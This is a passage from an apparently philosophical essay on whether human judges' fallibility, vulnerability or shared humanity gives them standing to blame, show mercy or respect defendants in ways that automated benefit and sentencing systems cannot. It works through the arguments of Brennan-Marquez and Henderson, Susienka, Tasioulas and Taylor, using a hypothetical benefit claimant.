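Frank Pasquale, who reviewed the article favourably for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, would still extend its argument to agencies. He thinks bureaucracies owe people a hearing before someone who can understand and experience the need that follows a loss of benefits. Because this claim is about understanding, it would favour an official who had once been unable to pay her rent over one who merely might be. Pryce could not use it to object to a foreign official who knew poverty well but could never claim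 British benefits.

### Unequal societies

Sparks and Jayaram raise a more general objection. Judges and administrators often hold their posts for years and decide about people who are much less fortunate and whose circumstances they are unlikely ever to face. If machine judgment is troubling because it lacks role-reversibility, so is much human judgment.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept that existing institutions may fail their test. They treat role-reversibility as a matter of degree, so a closed and privileged judiciary has less of it than a jury. On this view, the objection is a fair complaint about courts, and the remedy is to recruit judges more widely.

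The reply is consistent, but if a remote official has very little role-reversibility to begin with, replacing her with a machine loses very little. The argument would then protect juries far better than the officials and judges who decide most cases, and it would be weakest in the most unequal societies. Its defenders can answer that a state can appoint different judges but can't expose a machine to the law. That is a good reason not to automate an institution that is about to be reformed, but it is less persuasive where nobody has reformed the institution for a century.

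Inequality also affects who faces a machine. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque (2024) defines this privilege as the unearned ability to bypass AI and get personal treatment from a human. In one of her examples, which comes from a parent involved with American child welfare services, predictive systems flag poor families who seek publicly funded mental health care, while the state does not see families who pay private therapists for the same conditions. She argues that exclusion from a useful system is a disadvantage, but that being able to opt out of a punitive one is a form of power.

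Her work suggests applying the test to the people who choose the system. The minister who buys a fraud detector for housing benefit will probably never be scored by it, and neither will the officials who set its threshold. Pryce could have a human caseworker and still be subject to a rule written by people it will never apply to. But Lévesque objects to a double standard, which a state could end by subjecting everyone to the same machine. A tax authority that scored every return, including the minister's, would meet that objection without any human decision-makers. Whether the result was tolerable would depend on the other harms she attributes to automation, such as reducing people to crude categories and assuming that their future will resemble their past.

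### Could a machine treat people more equally?

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies to the 2019 article in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He accepts that human judges must satisfy role-reversibility, but he regards it as a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, a rule against betting on matches keeps human referees honest but is pointless for an electronic line-caller, which has no money to bet. Similarly, one reason to keep judges under the law is to stop them from favouring their own class, and that reason does not apply to a machine, which belongs to no class.

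This is a serious objection to anyone who values role-reversibility for what it prevents. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that they value it for its own sake, because a community that judges its own members is doing something no outside service can do for it. The dispute is then about whether self-judgment is an end in itself. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also rejects AI judges, arguing in a separate paper, *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, that their outputs come from correlations in legal texts and lack the kind of rationale a valid judicial decision needs.

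Sparks and Jayaram go further and argue that equality gives a positive reason to automate. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices at will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because her treatment depends on his staying kind. Official discretion is a little like this. When the law lets police search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", people depend on the officer's judgment even if the officer means well. A machine has no will or moods, and nobody has to flatter it or regards it as a social superior.

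Lavine's account of sentencing illustrates their worry. He writes that the judge has all the power and the defendant none, and that the only restraint on the judge, apart from the statutory limit, is internal. He offers this as a reason for humility, but defendants might reasonably prefer a restraint they could see.

An obvious objection is that a machine carries out the will of whoever built it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a rule fixed in advance is still better than a new decision by an official each time, because people can plan around it. But they accept that automation reduces domination only if citizens have equal control over the system and can contest its results. Pryce's agency meets neither condition very well, and she could not have planned around the threshold because she had never heard of it.

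After making this case, Sparks and Jayaram admit that most people would still feel uneasy if a machine sentenced them to prison, even justly. They trace the unease to another kind of reversal, in which the defendant can evaluate the judge in return and blame or resent her for a bad decision. In a caste system, by contrast, the lower castes have no standing to reproach the upper ones. People can criticise a machine but cannot sensibly resent it, and its designers can often say that they did not foresee the case. Sparks and Jayaram aren't sure whether a democracy needs this sort of blame or whether criticism is enough.

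Their version handles the difficult cases much better than the original. A deported man can blame the immigration judge even though she could never be in his position, and Linda Sparkman, the woman sterilised on Stump's order, could blame him even though she could not win damages. But this version is far from role-reversibility, because it requires the judge to be able to act badly and feel the force of a reproach, rather than to live under the law she applies.

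### Fallibility or equality under law?

To meet the 2019 argument's condition about robot defendants, a sentence would have to take away something that mattered to the robot. Being a defendant in name is not enough. Courts already convict and fine companies, and in 1386 a court in Falaise, in Normandy, had a sow executed for killing a child, but this does not qualify companies or pigs to sit on a jury. A show of remorse would not be enough either, because engineers could program a robot to look remorseful on its way to jail, as Pasquale points out in Jotwell.

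The machine would also have to be subject to the same law as Pryce. If it could be switched off for breaking rules written for machines, it would be a peer only of other machines. Like an immigration judge ruling on a foreigner's case, it would be subject to its own law but not to the one that binds the person it judges.

None of these conditions concerns a tendency to make mistakes. A judge who never misjudges a case and never breaks a law is still exposed to judgment, because a neighbour could falsely accuse her of theft and a jury could believe him. She therefore satisfies role-reversibility completely. A program does not satisfy it at all, even if it gets one case in five wrong. Vulnerability to harm matters only because someone who can lose nothing cannot really be penalised.

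The argument is therefore about equality under law. *Strange Loops* (2019), an article Brennan-Marquez co-wrote on human involvement in automated decisions, likewise describes it as a claim that equality requires reversibility between decision-makers and the people affected. Pasquale reads it as part of the rule of law, under which anyone who applies the law must also be eligible to be subject to it.

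The phrase about the grace of God introduces the idea of moral fallibility. Lavine says that he is not "intrinsically better or more virtuous" than the people he sentences, which suggests that in their circumstances he might have done what they did. Many judges would find that humbling, and it may well make them more courteous in court. But moral fallibility is an additional premise. A judge who knew that she would never cheat on a benefit claim would still be bound by the law against it, and on Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's account she could still judge Pryce as an equal.

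## Must a judge be capable of wrongdoing to blame or to show mercy?

Even if a faultless judge can be Pryce's equal under the law, some philosophers think such a judge would lack something important. She may find it hard to be merciful because she has no faults of her own to remember, and Pryce might ask what entitles someone so different to blame her.

### Seneca on the judge's own faults

The Stoic philosopher Seneca wrote *On Mercy* for the emperor Nero, whom he advised. He asks Nero to imagine Rome with only the people a strict judge would acquit. The city would be almost empty, because everyone has done wrong, whether gravely or in small ways, on purpose or through chance or bad company. In *On Anger*, he says we can judge fairly only if we first accept that nobody is without fault. Someone who remembers their own lies will be less indignant about Pryce's, and so less inclined to punish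 her harshly.

Nussbaum (1993), in *Equity and Mercy*, builds on Seneca's advice by asking judges to follow an offender's life as a good reader follows a character in a novel, noticing how events made it harder for the offender to act well. *Explanation and Condemnation*, a chapter on how understanding people affects our judgment of them, summarizes her view as the claim that sensitivity to how vulnerable people are to adverse circumstances inclines us to mercy. A judge who read Pryce's file this way would ask what Pryce thought would happen to her rent if she reported three weeks of cleaning work.

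US Supreme Court justice Clarence Thomas has objected to appeals of this kind. *Compassion*, another of Nussbaum's works, reports his view that dwelling on a defendant's disadvantaged background gives people too little credit for agency and responsibility. But Nussbaum's judge can still find Pryce guilty and hold her responsible, while taking her circumstances into account when deciding how severely to punish her.

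Nussbaum's method requires a judge to understand how people come to do wrong, which she could learn from books, other defendants or her own life. Personal experience does not always help. The psychologists Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loran Nordgren reported in 2015 that people who had got through unemployment judged an unemployed man who turned to selling drugs more harshly than people who had never lost a job did. The researchers suggest that people forget how hard such a time was and remember mainly that they coped. Their study was about hardship rather than guilt, but a judge who had once resisted the temptation to cheat could easily think the same way about Pryce.

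Henderson and Brennan-Marquez make a stronger claim than Seneca does. In a 2023 article, they argue that role-reversibility facilitates mercy, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. This impossibility does not follow from the claim about role-reversibility. If exposure to the same punishment makes mercy easier, a judge without that exposure may merely find mercy harder. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, more cautiously says that mercy will be "far harder to automate" because it is by definition undeserved and legal rules therefore cannot fully explain it.

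### Can mercy be unjust?

If a court gives Pryce a lighter sentence because she panicked about her rent, it may be recognizing that her wrong was less serious. Lawyers call this equity, the adjustment of a general rule to fit a particular case. McLeod (2024), in *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution*, reserves the word "mercy" for withholding punishment that the offender deserves. On this definition, a judge would show mercy by deciding that Pryce deserved three months in prison and then giving her community service because Pryce's son was dying.

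Correcting the agency's mistake about Pryce's brother would be an act of justice, not of blame or mercy. In a chapter of *On Mercy* that Merlin CCC (2023) reproduces in English, Seneca writes that searching out the truth and protecting the innocent belong to justice.

Immanuel Kant thought that letting off the guilty could wrong other people. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he calls the right to pardon the most slippery of a ruler's rights. He says a ruler may forgive an offence against himself but does his subjects a great injustice if he lets one citizen off for a crime against another. Seneca had seen part of this difficulty, and says in the same chapter that being easygoing about somebody else's pain is not mercy, just as giving away somebody else's money is not generosity.

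Pryce's offence is closer to Kant's exception than most, since the agency she cheated belongs to the state. An assault victim would have a stronger complaint if the court spared his attacker. McLeod replies that the state punishes on behalf of the whole community rather than the victim, so it may also withhold punishment for the community's sake. She would not give victims a veto, because they tend to exaggerate the wrong done to them. She would prefer a jury to decide on mercy, since twelve people chosen at random represent the community better than one judge.

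The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy raises the different difficulty that you can waive only what you have a right to, whereas a judge has a duty to impose the just sentence. On this view, judges never show mercy in their official role, though a head of state might. Perry describes and criticises the view in *Mercy*. McLeod proposes changing judges' duties by statute. Judges would first decide what the offender deserves, then consider any evidence in favour of mercy, and then check that leniency would not endanger anyone. They would have to explain any reduction openly, so that the defendant did not mistake it for an error or an attempt to save on prison places.

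The statute would answer Murphy, but an equally guilty defendant who received no mercy could still complain of unfairness. In practice the person left out may belong to a group that judges find less sympathetic. *When Mercy Discriminates*, an essay on racial disparities in American criminal law, favours broad, transparent categories of eligibility and cites examples of clemency and compassionate release that avoided racial disparities this way. According to *Mercy in Context*, defenders of mercy also think it unjust to refuse even to hear pleas for mercy, because the refusal excludes morally important facts that the criminal law has ignored.

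Even if mercy is good, Pryce may have no right to it. Tasioulas (2025), in *To the shoemakers and the ship builders*, lists mercy among the values that matter even though we do not think we have a right to them. So if a machine sentenced her to exactly what she deserved, she could object that she had lost the chance to ask for mercy, but not that she had been denied something she was owed. McLeod would protect that chance by letting defendants appeal if a judge refused to consider mercy at all.

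### Could an algorithm be merciful?

Dagan and Baron (2023), in *The Compassionate Computer*, argue that an algorithm could incorporate mercy, at least to some extent. They separate "justice mercy", which adjusts a sentence to keep it proportionate, from "pure mercy", which departs from justice. An example of justice mercy is a shorter term for someone whose illness would make prison unusually harsh. A deductive algorithm, which applies rules to the facts, can make such an adjustment as long as it can be calculated. For pure mercy, which is unpredictable, they mainly propose an inductive algorithm, which finds patterns in examples.

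A program that applied such rules well could be very useful to defendants. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) uses sentencing to show why it can be wrong to apply a rule to everyone when the consequences are serious. A good system might identify some exceptions that a tired judge would miss. But finding an exception is a matter of equity, because it means deciding that the rule is wrong for a particular person, and the judge who spares Pryce because her son is dying does not claim that the rule was wrong for her.

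It is harder to see how an inductive algorithm could show pure mercy. Suppose it learns from old cases that judges usually spare parents whose children are dying. If it applies that pattern every time, the leniency becomes a policy, and a parent it overlooked could fairly demand the same treatment. The program could also copy judges' habit of sparing people who resemble them. And it might miss suffering that earlier judges ignored. For example, a program trained on cases from 1960 would probably rarely recommend leniency for women who killed violent husbands. *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026) argues that automated adjudication interferes with the law's ability to help people become better at seeing what is morally important.

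Making an automated system unpredictable would not make it merciful. A lottery that released one prisoner in fifty would follow no rule about who deserved to go, but nobody would have shown the winners mercy. In Perry's analysis, someone is merciful when they freely choose lenient over harsh treatment to benefit the other person, and overcome a motivation to be harsh. They need not feel compassion. If Perry is right, Pryce's fraud system could produce a lighter sentence but could not be merciful, because it has no motivation to overcome.

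*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand* (2022), which presents a model trained on earlier sentences, also says that we cannot expect AI to be merciful. It concludes that judges must keep some discretion, even though this will make sentences somewhat inconsistent.

None of this shows that a merciful person must be capable of wrongdoing. One of Perry's examples is a creditor who forgives a debt, which a creditor can do without ever having owed money. Christians, Jews and Muslims regard God as supremely merciful without thinking that God has faults. McLeod does connect mercy with fallibility, writing that the giver affirms a shared humanity that exposes both people to suffering and "moral error". This may explain why mercy from another person can comfort Pryce in a way that the same reduction from a formula would not. But it describes what human mercy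 can express and doesn't show that mercy is impossible without shared faults.

### Who may blame?

Suppose the judge who tries Pryce has been hiding rental income from the tax authority for years. Even if everything she says about Pryce's dishonesty is correct, Pryce may still question her standing to blame.

R. Jay Wallace, an American philosopher, explained this objection in a 2010 article as a matter of equality. He argued that anyone who blames other people commits herself to examining her own conduct by the same standard. A hypocrite refuses, and so claims a protection from blame that she denies to everyone else. But Macalester Bell argued in 2013 that hypocrisy, though a fault, does not remove a person's standing to blame.

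On Wallace's account, a past wrong does not disqualify a judge forever, because the hypocrite's fault is that she still makes an exception for herself when she blames others. If the judge had once cheated, admitted it and repaid the money, she could condemn Pryce's conduct without making that exception.

A judge who is secretly committing the defendant's own offence shares his moral failings about as fully as anyone could, yet she is the clearest example of someone who should not blame him. This is a problem for anyone who wants judges to share the moral failings of the people they judge. The argument for shared fallibility therefore has to concern what a judge is capable of doing, rather than what she has done. On this view, blame is a practice among people who can all do wrong and are all open to reproach.

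### A judge who has never done wrong

In the Gospel of John, Jesus tells a crowd that wants to stone a woman for adultery that whoever is without sin should throw the first stone. Taken literally, this gives a judge who has never knowingly done anything wrong better standing to condemn than anyone else in the courtroom. But Jesus, whom Christians believe to be without sin, then declines to condemn the woman, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that mercy comes from remembering one's own guilt.

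Seneca would say that every judge has done wrong. In *On Mercy*, he writes that even someone who has purified his mind so well that nothing can lead him astray reached innocence by doing wrong. That is probably true of human beings, but it does not explain why a judge who had never done wrong would lose her standing.

Pryce might complain that the judge has no idea how strong temptation can be. If so, she may be wrong about how culpable Pryce is, and she should listen more carefully to people who know better. But this complaint is about the judge's understanding, and it would apply equally to a judge who had committed many crimes out of greed but had never been afraid of losing her home.

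The blameless judge could still do wrong tomorrow, unlike a being with what Kant calls a "holy will", which by its nature always acts rightly. Kant says that the word "ought" does not apply to such a will. If blaming Pryce means holding her to a demand that also binds the person who blames her, a being with a holy will could not blame her, because demands do not bind it as they bind her. This is a good argument that blame requires the capacity to do wrong, but it depends on that view of blame.

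The argument matters mainly for what it implies about machines, since courts do not have to choose between human judges and beings with a holy will. Pryce's fraud system cannot do wrong either, but for a different reason. A holy will always follows moral reasons, while the system, on most views, cannot understand them. Even if the capacity to do wrong did not matter in itself, the system would lack standing to blame her because it could not be responsible for the accusation.

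### Condemning on behalf of a community

A judge also differs from a neighbour who tells Pryce off, because she speaks for other people. Isaac Taylor's *Justice by Algorithm* (2023) bases an argument about sentencing on this. He compares Judge Judy, who decides every sentence herself, with Judge Joe, who always follows ProTRACTOR, a program that is as good at choosing sentences as Judy is. Taylor asks whether anything is lost when judges behave like Joe.

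His answer relies on Joel Feinberg's view that punishment expresses resentment and disapproval, and so differs from a mere penalty such as a parking fine. Taylor argues that a judge uses the length of a sentence to tell the offender, in Robert Nozick's phrase, "this is how wrong what you did was". Condemning offenders also shows victims that their community takes their rights seriously. In Taylor's view, Joe's sentences do not condemn anyone, because Joe has not considered how wrong anything was.

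Critics of Feinberg say that a community could condemn a crime in a public statement, without the harsh treatment of punishment. Taylor does not need to refute them, because if another purpose, such as reducing crime, justifies the punishment, the condemnation that comes with sentencing is a further benefit and adds no harsh treatment.

Joe lacks a kind of responsibility for the individual sentences, which are not his own. He may be to blame for trusting ProTRACTOR, and it would make sense to ask him why he does. But if the program had a racial bias that nobody could have discovered in advance, we could learn nothing about Joe's values from its sentences. A minister can condemn a massacre in words that a speechwriter chose, but only if she has read them and means them. Joe, however, reads out a number without knowing the reasons for it.

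Taylor considers three rules about who must control sentencing decisions:

- Judges must have meaningful control. Taylor thinks this may be too difficult to achieve, because judges may not understand the program or may trust it too much.
- Some human must have it. This is too weak, because a private company's programmers have no standing to condemn anybody in the community's name.
- Public agents must have it. Taylor adopts this rule and calls it "meaningful public control". A public agent is someone who acts for the political community, such as a judge or an official in a public agency that designs the algorithm.

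Employees of a private contractor can also count as public agents if democratic bodies control their work closely enough. If a company designs its own program and keeps it secret, as Northpointe did with COMPAS, its employees probably would not qualify. Machine learning is another obstacle, because when a program learns from data how to weigh the facts, there may be no one responsible for its recommendations.

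Under Taylor's rule, no official would have to look at Pryce's case before a program sentenced her. People in a public agency could decide in advance how severely to treat each kind of fraud, and he thinks they would implicitly condemn the offenders by doing so. That seems to credit them with too much, because they can hold a view about benefit fraud in general but have never heard of Pryce or her three weeks of late wages, so they cannot tell her how wrong her own act was. Taylor could reply that English law imposes a life sentence for murder whatever the judge thinks, and few people would say that the sentence fails to condemn the murderer. But in those cases a jury has heard the evidence and found the defendant guilty, or the defendant has admitted the crime.

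Taylor's argument does not depend on fallibility. An official who never made a mistake or did wrong could condemn Pryce on the community's behalf, if the official was responsible for the sentence and had the authority to impose it. The official might not even need to belong to the community. Hong Kong's highest court has long included judges from Britain and Australia, and they seem to meet Taylor's test because they act under the authority of Hong Kong's law.

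If the judge speaks for the community, the community's own conduct matters too. Taylor discusses the philosopher Tommie Shelby's argument that a state may lose its standing to condemn crimes if it is complicit in them or commits similar wrongs. Shelby suggests that such a state should punish only to contain violence, without claiming moral superiority. After Robodebt's unlawful debts, the Australian government would have been badly placed to condemn someone like Pryce for taking money she was not owed. Neither a blameless judge nor an accurate machine could have restored its standing. Taylor still wants public officials to control sentencing in such a state, because their involvement may make its hypocrisy easier to see.

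### Sentences and benefit payments

These arguments fit Pryce's criminal trial well. If the court convicts her, somebody will tell her in public that she acted dishonestly and how serious her dishonesty was. She can reasonably want that person to have considered what she did and to be answerable for the judgment. She also has a strong interest in being able to ask for mercy.

The agency's decision about Pryce's housing benefit, by contrast, does not condemn her. It calculates that a claimant who shares her home with another adult should receive less, and a computer can do that without claiming any standing to blame. Pryce may have other reasons to want an official to look at her file, including the recognition respect that Susienka thinks people are owed, but those reasons are separate from the argument about blame.

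A finding of fraud is different, even when an agency makes it, because it accuses someone of wrongdoing. People accused through Michigan's MiDAS system with no human involvement had good reason to object that nobody had judged them to have committed fraud. A fraud score that only prompts an official to check an address is not yet an accusation, although it may lead to a letter that makes one.

Agencies can sometimes show mercy without blaming anyone. Perry's creditor may spare a debtor who has simply been unlucky, and a benefits agency is often a creditor. Suppose the agency overpaid Pryce £400 through its own error, and the law allowed it to recover the money or write it off. An official who was inclined to collect the money but let Pryce keep it to spare her would be merciful in Perry's sense. The official would need discretion and a wish to help, but would not need to have been in debt.

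## Does respect for a person require a decision-maker who is vulnerable too?

Susienka argues that some decisions can be disrespectful because no human being has taken them on as their own, even if they are correct and accuse nobody. Pryce could make this complaint about the agency's decision to stop her housing benefit. She could not complain that a machine without standing has blamed her, because the decision condemns nobody. Lawyers who read Article 6 of the European Convention in the light of dignity need an argument like Susienka's.

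### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka begins with the duties that come with particular roles, such as the care a doctor owes her own patients and the justice and respect a judge owes the defendants in her courtroom. She fears that the judge will stop doing her job of sentencing defendants, even though everyone in the courtroom knows the job is hers. This differs from the "responsibility gap" that philosophers who write about autonomous weapons often worry about, in which something goes wrong and nobody can tell who should answer for it.

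Susienka takes the idea of recognition respect, the respect owed to anyone simply as a person, from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. When a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment that would save a patient's life, she thinks recognition respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight". That person must endorse the decision for this particular individual, knowing what it will do to his life, and must tell him about it. A judge who only reads out a program's sentence tells the defendant the decision without endorsing it, which is partly why Susienka doubts that a power to override the program is enough.

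Susienka argues that a court run by an unbiased machine would treat everyone the same without recognising anyone as a moral equal. Susienka offers this as a reply to critics who might say that such a court would respect everyone equally.

Susienka's last step is to argue that an AI system cannot bear the weight of such a decision. She says that AI systems lack self-consciousness and emotions, have no body like ours, and do not share the vulnerability that can give rise to compassion. She thinks having these traits helps people make genuine moral judgments and convey respect sincerely. Vulnerability is only one of several reasons she gives.

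Susienka also objects that AI systems judge people by statistics. "I deserve a judgment about my case," she writes, "not a report about people like me". This is a fair complaint about the fraud score that stopped Pryce's benefit, but it is less convincing against a language model that reads Pryce's bank statements and her letter about her brother. Human officials also generalise from the claimants they have seen. To rule out the language model, Susienka has to rely on her claim that it cannot take responsibility for what it decides.

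### What happens to people who stop deciding

Susienka's second claim is that handing over decisions harms the people who used to make them. She follows the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that democracies start to break down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for how their society runs. She also cites the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who says that in a free society any statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence herself is more likely to wonder whether the law is right than someone who forwards a program's output. Susienka's examples of people who questioned whether to follow the law include those who defied the US Fugitive Slave Act and jurors who refused to apply the law.

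The philosophers Tamez and Symons, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, similarly worry that judges could lose their capacity for independent judgment by handing mental work to AI. They cite evidence from education that people can lose skills this way.

Pryce could fairly object if a court gave her a less accurate judge to keep the judge in practice, since she would be risking her liberty to develop someone else's moral judgment. Susienka can answer that Pryce is a citizen as well as a defendant, and benefits from living under laws that someone keeps questioning. But that benefit does not require a human in every case, since judges who decided one case in five themselves might stay alert to bad laws. The second claim is therefore a good reason to keep some human judges, but only the claim about recognition respect could give Pryce a right to one.

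### Reciprocity and solidarity

The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas has a similar view but bases it less on vulnerability. His *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence* describes people who apply for jobs for months or years without anyone reading their applications, because software rejects them first. Even if the software chooses as well as a human recruiter would, he finds the process cold, alienating and potentially disrespectful.

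Tasioulas draws on the philosopher David Wiggins, who thinks our shared human nature helps us understand one another and underlies a solidarity that leads us to condemn treating people as mere tools. Tasioulas concludes that automated decisions lose a valuable "human solidarity and reciprocity", in which people recognise each other as fellow human beings and decide about each other on that basis.

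In later work, Tasioulas emphasises reason more than human nature. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2024), he describes reciprocity as the mutual recognition and exercise of rational agency. A citizen can understand the law and guide her conduct by it, while the judge commits herself to applying the same law and answers for her decision. Tasioulas illustrates this with two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. The free doctor explains the illness to his patient, listens to him and gets his consent before prescribing. The slave doctor, who mostly treats other slaves, hurries between patients and prescribes by trial and error without explaining anything.

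Plato's example suggests that shared vulnerability is not enough for respect. Like his patients, the slave doctor is a slave and can fall ill, yet he treats them with what Plato calls the arrogance of a tyrant. He fails to respect them because he will not reason with them.

In Schmidt Sciences' *Q&A with John Tasioulas, AI2050 Senior Fellow*, Tasioulas supports a right to a human decision. He says it is primarily a right to have a human make the decision, rather than to appeal to a human after a machine has made it, so review on request would not satisfy it. He adds that the right covers only some decisions, and that working out which ones is the difficult part.

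Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, writes that patients may care only that a cancer diagnosis is accurate, not whether a person or a machine makes it. He contrasts this with sentencing by a robot judge, which would lack reciprocity among fellow citizens even if it were less biased than sentencing by a human. He does not think reciprocity must always take priority, and he expects the answer to depend on the area of law, the values at stake and the resources available.

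This seems to conflict with Susienka, who treats doctors and judges alike. But a diagnosis is a finding of fact, whereas refusing to fund a treatment is a decision about what to do with someone's life. A patient may accept a program reading her scan but still want a doctor to tell her the result and discuss what to do next. Finding out where Pryce's brother lives is like the diagnosis, while Pryce's criminal sentence is a decision about her life.

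Her housing benefit is harder to classify, because the facts determine whether she is entitled to it, but she could lose her home without it. Tasioulas's concern extends to decisions about what a person is entitled to, so it might cover the benefit. Susienka would let public debate decide which cases need a human, and expects them to be those that affect people's liberty, health and relationships.

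### The dignity of a judge

Tamez and Symons are concerned with the judge's dignity. They distinguish intrinsic dignity, which everyone has by being human, from social dignity, which depends on a person's standing in a community or role. They argue that nothing can reduce intrinsic dignity, but that AI can reduce social dignity. A judge gains social dignity when the state appoints her, and keeps it by being fair and giving reasons for her decisions.

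Tamez and Symons insist that judicial dignity belongs to the person who holds the office rather than to the office itself. In one of their examples, a stranger spits near the feet of an appellate judge called Cynthia as she walks to lunch. He does not know she is a judge, so he has insulted her as a member of the community but has not lowered her standing as a judge.

They think a judge puts this dignity at risk if she relies on an AI system she cannot explain, because giving reasons is central to her role. They would let judges use AI much as they use law clerks, to find information and draft memos, as long as judges understand its limits and make the final decision themselves.

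Susienka can still say that AI threatens human dignity, because she accepts, as Tamez and Symons do, that people can fail to respect someone's dignity without taking it away. Pryce complains that the agency has ignored her worth, and she can do so without claiming that she is now worth less.

It is less clear why a defendant should care about a judge's standing. Tamez and Symons consider the objection that fairer results and fewer people in prison would justify lowering the status of judges. They reply mainly that the benefits of current tools are not yet large enough to justify this. Their reply will weaken if the tools improve.

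Their remarks about juries suggest a better one. Jurors deliberate in secret, yet Tamez and Symons think we can accept this secrecy because we trust the procedure and can trace the decision to an individual. If so, judicial dignity matters to defendants mainly because it gives them someone answerable for the result, and a judge's prestige is worth protecting only as far as it helps do that.

### Cold and hurried judges

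Respect does not seem to be mainly a feeling, though Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". Suppose the judge who sentences Pryce has read every page of the file, asks about her rent and explains the sentence clearly, but feels nothing. A second judge weeps at Pryce's story but has not opened the file. The second judge does not seem to show more respect than the first.

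A judge's manner does not reliably show what she feels. Tamez and Symons cite the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who associates dignity with calmness, restraint and reserve. On that view, a judge may look cold because she is doing her job well.

Susienka can reply that a judge bears the weight mainly by considering what the sentence will mean for Pryce and making the decision her own. Feelings usually accompany this and suggest that she understands what she is doing. A judge who had never felt anything about sending people to prison might not grasp what prison is like. This reply is plausible, but it makes emotion a sign of understanding. A machine's lack of emotion would then count against it only if the machine could not understand the decision in some other way.

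A bigger problem for Susienka's argument is that a judge with forty cases to finish before lunch cannot give each defendant the attention Susienka describes. By that standard, many busy courts already fail to respect people, even without AI. Susienka could accept this, since she wants society to repair its institutions rather than give up on them.

Tasioulas answers a similar charge, that he compares machines with ideal judges instead of real ones. He says that human judging at least makes reciprocity possible, so people can hope for it. That is little comfort to the fortieth defendant, but she does have a reason to ask for more time, because it could help a human judge treat her properly, whereas it would not make a program answerable to her.

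The appeal to hope is weaker if the state does not intend to pay for more judges. Susienka concedes that AI might sometimes be the best option overall, and sometimes better than long delays. She also would not stop people from having an AI judge if they wanted one, for instance because human officials had repeatedly treated them unfairly. This suggests that the affected person may claim a human decision or give it up, as with the opt-out that some policies offer.

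### Respect without a personal encounter

Institutions often treat people well without personal contact. A pension paid on time spares pensioners from having to ask for it, and anonymous marking protects students from an examiner's prejudices. Tasioulas notes that an elderly person may be less embarrassed if a robot helps her bathe. Pryce might likewise prefer a check of her records to an interview about who sleeps in her home.

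Tamez and Symons cite the philosopher Avishai Margalit's view that institutions should not humiliate the people subject to them. A benefits agency could do much to avoid humiliating claimants by writing clear letters, paying promptly and making mistakes easy to correct, even if claimants rarely spoke to anyone.

Susienka can accept most of these examples, because her argument concerns high-stakes decisions and does not obviously require a meeting. The examiner reads the student's essay without meeting her. Susienka's argument requires somebody to consider the particular case and take responsibility for the outcome, which an official can do from a file.

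The main disagreement is over whether an agency respects a claimant when it uses a machine to refuse her something important, if the refusal is correct, the rules are fair and the explanation is clear. The agency's defenders could say that the officials who wrote the rules showed respect for every claimant in advance. Susienka thinks recognition respect is missing if responsibility is spread so thinly across a community that nobody feels it. Tasioulas also says that a system's designers answer in a diffuse way to everyone it affects, while a judge answers more directly to the person she sentences.

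This difference seems to matter to some defendants. Tasioulas quotes the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who says the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge even though they know a human might make more mistakes. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. The offenders' preference makes sense in criminal sentencing, because a sentence expresses a view of what they did. Someone waiting for housing benefit might care much more about a quick and correct payment.

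### A machine with moral standing

A machine that could suffer would be vulnerable and might have moral standing, meaning that people would owe it some consideration for its own sake. These traits alone would not enable it to show a defendant recognition respect. Dogs have both, but they cannot show this respect because they cannot take responsibility for a decision.

A machine that could also reflect on its own goals and answer for its choices would be a much better candidate. In his earlier article, Tasioulas says that if machines came close to our general capacity for rational autonomy, there would be a case for giving them a moral status comparable to ours, with rights and responsibilities. His 2024 account of reciprocity, which rests on rational agency, would give little reason to reject such a machine as a judge. His appeal to shared human nature would still give a reason, because the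 machine would not be a human animal. The 2024 account is easier to defend, because if the machine could understand Pryce, reason with her and answer for her sentence, it is hard to see why its lack of human biology should matter.

Susienka says that even if a machine could bear moral weight, we would still have to ask whether to hand our responsibilities to something without the obligations that humans have to one another. But people can acquire obligations through a job. A doctor from abroad has duties to her patients as soon as she starts work at a hospital, and a machine capable of having duties might acquire them in the same way. Susienka could answer that citizens have a duty to judge each other themselves and may not delegate it. That argument would be about self-government, much like Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's, rather than vulnerability.

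### Vulnerability without fallibility

Susienka's argument is meant to hold even when the decision is correct, so she does not base it on fallibility. A judge who never made mistakes would still pass her test. Such a judge could fall ill, grieve or lose her home, and she could understand what prison would do to Pryce and her son and take responsibility for the sentence.

Separating a mother from her son would be hard even for a judge who was certain the decision was right. Susienka says that people often feel the significance of such choices even when they choose correctly. Fallibility might make the decision feel heavier, because a judge who could be wrong has another reason to worry.

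Fallibility also gives a judge a reason to listen. Plato's free doctor learns from his patients, and a defendant may likewise be able to show a fallible judge that she has misunderstood the case. An infallible judge would still need Pryce's evidence but would learn nothing from her arguments, so hearing them would be only a courtesy. Fallibility adds no more than this to Susienka's account, and only if the judge is willing to change her mind.

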